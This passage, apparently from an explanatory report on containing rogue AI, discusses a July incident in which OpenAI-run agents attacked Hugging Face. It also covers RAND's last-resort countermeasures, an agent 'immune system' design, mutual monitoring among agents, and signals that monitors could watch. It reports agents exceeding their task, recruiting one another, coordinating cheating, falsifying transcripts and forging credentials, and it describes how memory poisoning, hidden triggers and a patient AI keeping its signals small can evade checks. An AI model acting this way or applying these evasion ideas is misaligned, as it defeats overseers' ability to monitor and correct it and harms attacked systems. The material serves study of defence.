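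No single measure stopped the agents. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, and the investigators did not know why. Activity wound down, and Hugging Face cut access the next day, but other agents kept attacking OpenAI's network until the 19th. All of them depended on computers that OpenAI ran, so OpenAI could end the incident by stopping the runs. That would not have stopped a rogue AI that rented its own computers. The number of agents grew because OpenAI launched more and because agents recruited one another, not because they copied themselves. If they had doubled every day, their number would have grown about 4,000-fold during the 12-day delay.

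The incident is better evidence about coordination than about replication, and the evidence has gaps. The investigators relied on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that the system-level safeguards it uses for its public products would have recognized the attack as unsafe. If so, the main failure was running the strongest agents without the strongest monitoring. However, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators in a personal capacity, calls the attack a major warning shot that might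 be the last.

### Finding out who is attacking

For several days, Hugging Face knew that an AI had attacked it but not whose AI it was. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise on the same problem, in which participants played senior officials advising the American president on a worldwide cyberattack. They learned only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were responsible. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need, because otherwise governments would not know whether to threaten another country or ask for its help.

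Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, thought the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. He also compared the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that escaped and disrupted much of the early Internet. A shield that strikes back at the apparent source of an attack could turn a laboratory accident into a conflict. The July agents routed some of their activity through other companies' services, so the apparent source would often have been a bystander.

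### RAND's last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a senior scientist at RAND, considered what a government could do if an AI had already spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He examined whether three options that one country could in principle carry out alone and quickly were feasible, since people often mention such ideas without working out what they would involve.

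The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, where each would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can cause surges and damage power grids and electronics. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. An explosion at that height has a direct line of sight to about 3% of the Earth's surface. Reaching the whole planet would take at least 34 explosions, and more in practice because the areas overlap and the pulse weakens towards the edges. Hospitals, water pumps and food deliveries would fail along with the AI, while well-shielded computers with their own generators might keep running. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) also notes the risk that another nuclear power would retaliate. An attack on this scale could kill more people than many of the threats it was meant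 to stop.

The second option is to shut down the Internet. Governments can do this at home when a few companies control the connections. Egypt cut off nearly all of its Internet for five days in 2011, which the OECD estimated cost at least $90 million. But the world's Internet consists of more than 70,000 separately managed networks, and its designers built it to send traffic around failures. 112.ua's *How to Stop a Rampant AI*, a summary of reporting by Vox, suggests that a full shutdown may be impossible in practice. A successful one would halt payments, deliveries and much medical care, and it would stop defenders from coordinating. It could slow the AI's spread, but existing copies would keep running, and somebody would have to find them before restoring the connections.

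The remaining option is to send other software after the rogue AI. Vermeer considered "digital vermin", simple programs that would copy themselves and use up the computing power the AI needed, and "hunter-killer" AI that would find and attack it. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* ranks this as the least damaging of RAND's options. Both kinds of program would be active shields, with the same problems as others. The Welchia worm was meant to repair computers but clogged the Navy's network, and digital vermin would clog networks by design. A hunter-killer would have to be very capable to defeat a very capable AI, so its owner would need a way to stop it too.

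None of the three is reliable, which strengthens the case for acting before an AI spreads. Some writers would focus on protecting the targets it might attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that this would work whether the attacker was a rogue AI, a criminal using an open model or a company trying to seize power. Confining an AI protects only against that AI. But defenders have to protect power grids, banks, laboratories and people's judgement at once, while the AI needs only one weak target.

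### An immune system inside each agent

Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, propose putting the defence inside the agents. They argue that training an AI to have good values is not enough, because an attacker can hijack a well-behaved agent while it is working. In one experiment they cite, three false records planted in an agent's long-term memory redirected its choice of tools more than 70% of the time. A filter at the network's edge may not detect this, because the agent's request looks normal when it arrives.

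Their design has six layers.

| Layer | What it would do | Closest match in the body |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Use a secure chip to prove which agent and software are running | Intact DNA and its repair |
| L1 | Isolate risky operations and clean inputs before the model reads them | Skin |
| L2 | Apply fixed rules and look for known attacks within microseconds | Innate immunity |
| L3 | Create a new countermeasure, or "vaccine", for an unfamiliar attack | Adaptive immunity |
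| L4 | Check messages between agents and which agents trust one another | Cells watching their neighbours |
| L5 | Share successful vaccines with other agents | Immune memory and vaccination |

Some vaccines would be rules, such as a list of permitted tools. Others would change the model's internal calculations. Researchers can record a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, take the difference, and use it to push the model away from harmful reasoning as it runs. They can also load a small set of extra weights without restarting the model. Rules are easier to read and remove than these internal changes, but a cleverly worded input may get around them.

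Before releasing a vaccine, the system would test it on a collection of harmless behaviour, much as the thymus tests T cells, and reject it if it blocked more than a set share, typically between 1% and 5%. That limit is very tolerant, since an agent taking 1,000 harmless actions a day could lose 10 to 50 of them, whereas Anthropic's filters wrongly refused about 0.05% of requests. The limit applies to all of an agent's vaccines together, so an agent could carry at most 50 if each blocked a different 0.1% of harmless actions. Expiry dates, which Shen and colleagues include, would make room for new vaccines.

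They also model attacks that spread between agents as an epidemic. An outbreak shrinks if each infected agent infects fewer than one other, on average, before the network cleans it. If each would otherwise infect five others, the network has to protect more than 80% of agents, or more than 60% if it cleans them twice as fast. However, their equations drop agents whose protection lapses instead of making them vulnerable again, so the model would understate later outbreaks.

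Shen and colleagues call their shield a conceptual blueprint and acknowledge that they have run no large-scale experiments on how often it would block harmless actions, how quickly it would respond or how long attackers would need to evade it. Monitoring every step of an agent's reasoning might also make it too slow for some uses. Sharing vaccines is a further danger because each agent would accept any vaccine with a valid signature from a trusted agent. The July agents stole a signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials. An attacker who stole a trusted agent's key could send a harmful "vaccine" to every agent.

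### Agents that police one another

In a more ambitious proposal, whole societies of AI agents would monitor themselves, with each agent watching others and being watched in turn, as in the Foresight Institute's network of shields. The proposal starts from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that people will be unable to explain, predict or control sufficiently advanced AI, partly because they think and react too slowly. Supporters of mutual monitoring reply that AI monitors would not have that limit. They accept that nobody can predict every new ability, and want monitors to look for abnormal behaviour once it appears, then slow, isolate or stop the agent responsible.

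Supporters don't claim that mutual monitoring would be reliable. They compare it to the immune system, which misses some infections and sometimes attacks healthy tissue. Without an immune system, though, a small cut could be fatal. The comparison shows that a weak defence can be worth having if it does little harm itself, but not that mutual monitoring would be such a defence. Nobody has tested it among large numbers of agents with real freedom to act. Adding monitors would help less than it might seem, because AI models tend to make similar mistakes.

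The July agents are a discouraging example, because they often recognized that the attack on Hugging Face went beyond their task and joined it anyway. One paused over whether to run unauthorized code there, and another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. The agents developed rules, with commands such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, but used them to coordinate the cheating. Nobody had trained or instructed them to police one another, so monitors designed for the job could do better. Still, the episode shows a group of agents can develop rules that work against the people responsible for them. If monitors took their standards from the agents' own interactions, as some supporters want, they might treat a human shutting down an agent as a threat.

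### Judging a more capable system

Even a loyal monitor may be unable to tell what a more capable system intends. An AI that expected to lose a fight could behave well until it was strong enough to win, leaving no bad behaviour to detect before then. Its weights might not reveal the plan either. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a classifier can hide a trigger that no efficient test of the classifier's answers would find. That result concerns deliberate sabotage of fairly simple models, but it rules out a general guarantee that inspection will find hidden behaviour.

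Monitors can avoid part of the problem by watching for things a rogue AI would need, whatever it intended. It would have to move large files, open accounts, obtain chips and spend money. Cloud companies could check for these signals without understanding the AI's reasoning, just as Freitas wanted satellites to look for heat. They could also make every copy of the AI more expensive by renting chips only to customers whose identity they had confirmed.

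A patient AI could keep each of these signals small. In the earlier example, where copies save for 50 days to fund another, one copy would take about a year to become a thousand, and all of them together would look like a modest software business. Defenders would have that year to respond. They would have much less time if the AI could break into suitable computers instead of renting them, so fixing software flaws before such an AI exists would lengthen the response window more than improving the monitors would. The remaining danger is an AI that doesn't need to spread because people have already given it the computers, money and authority it would otherwise have to steal. Its copying, spending and network traffic would all look legitimate, so monitoring would again depend on judging its intentions.
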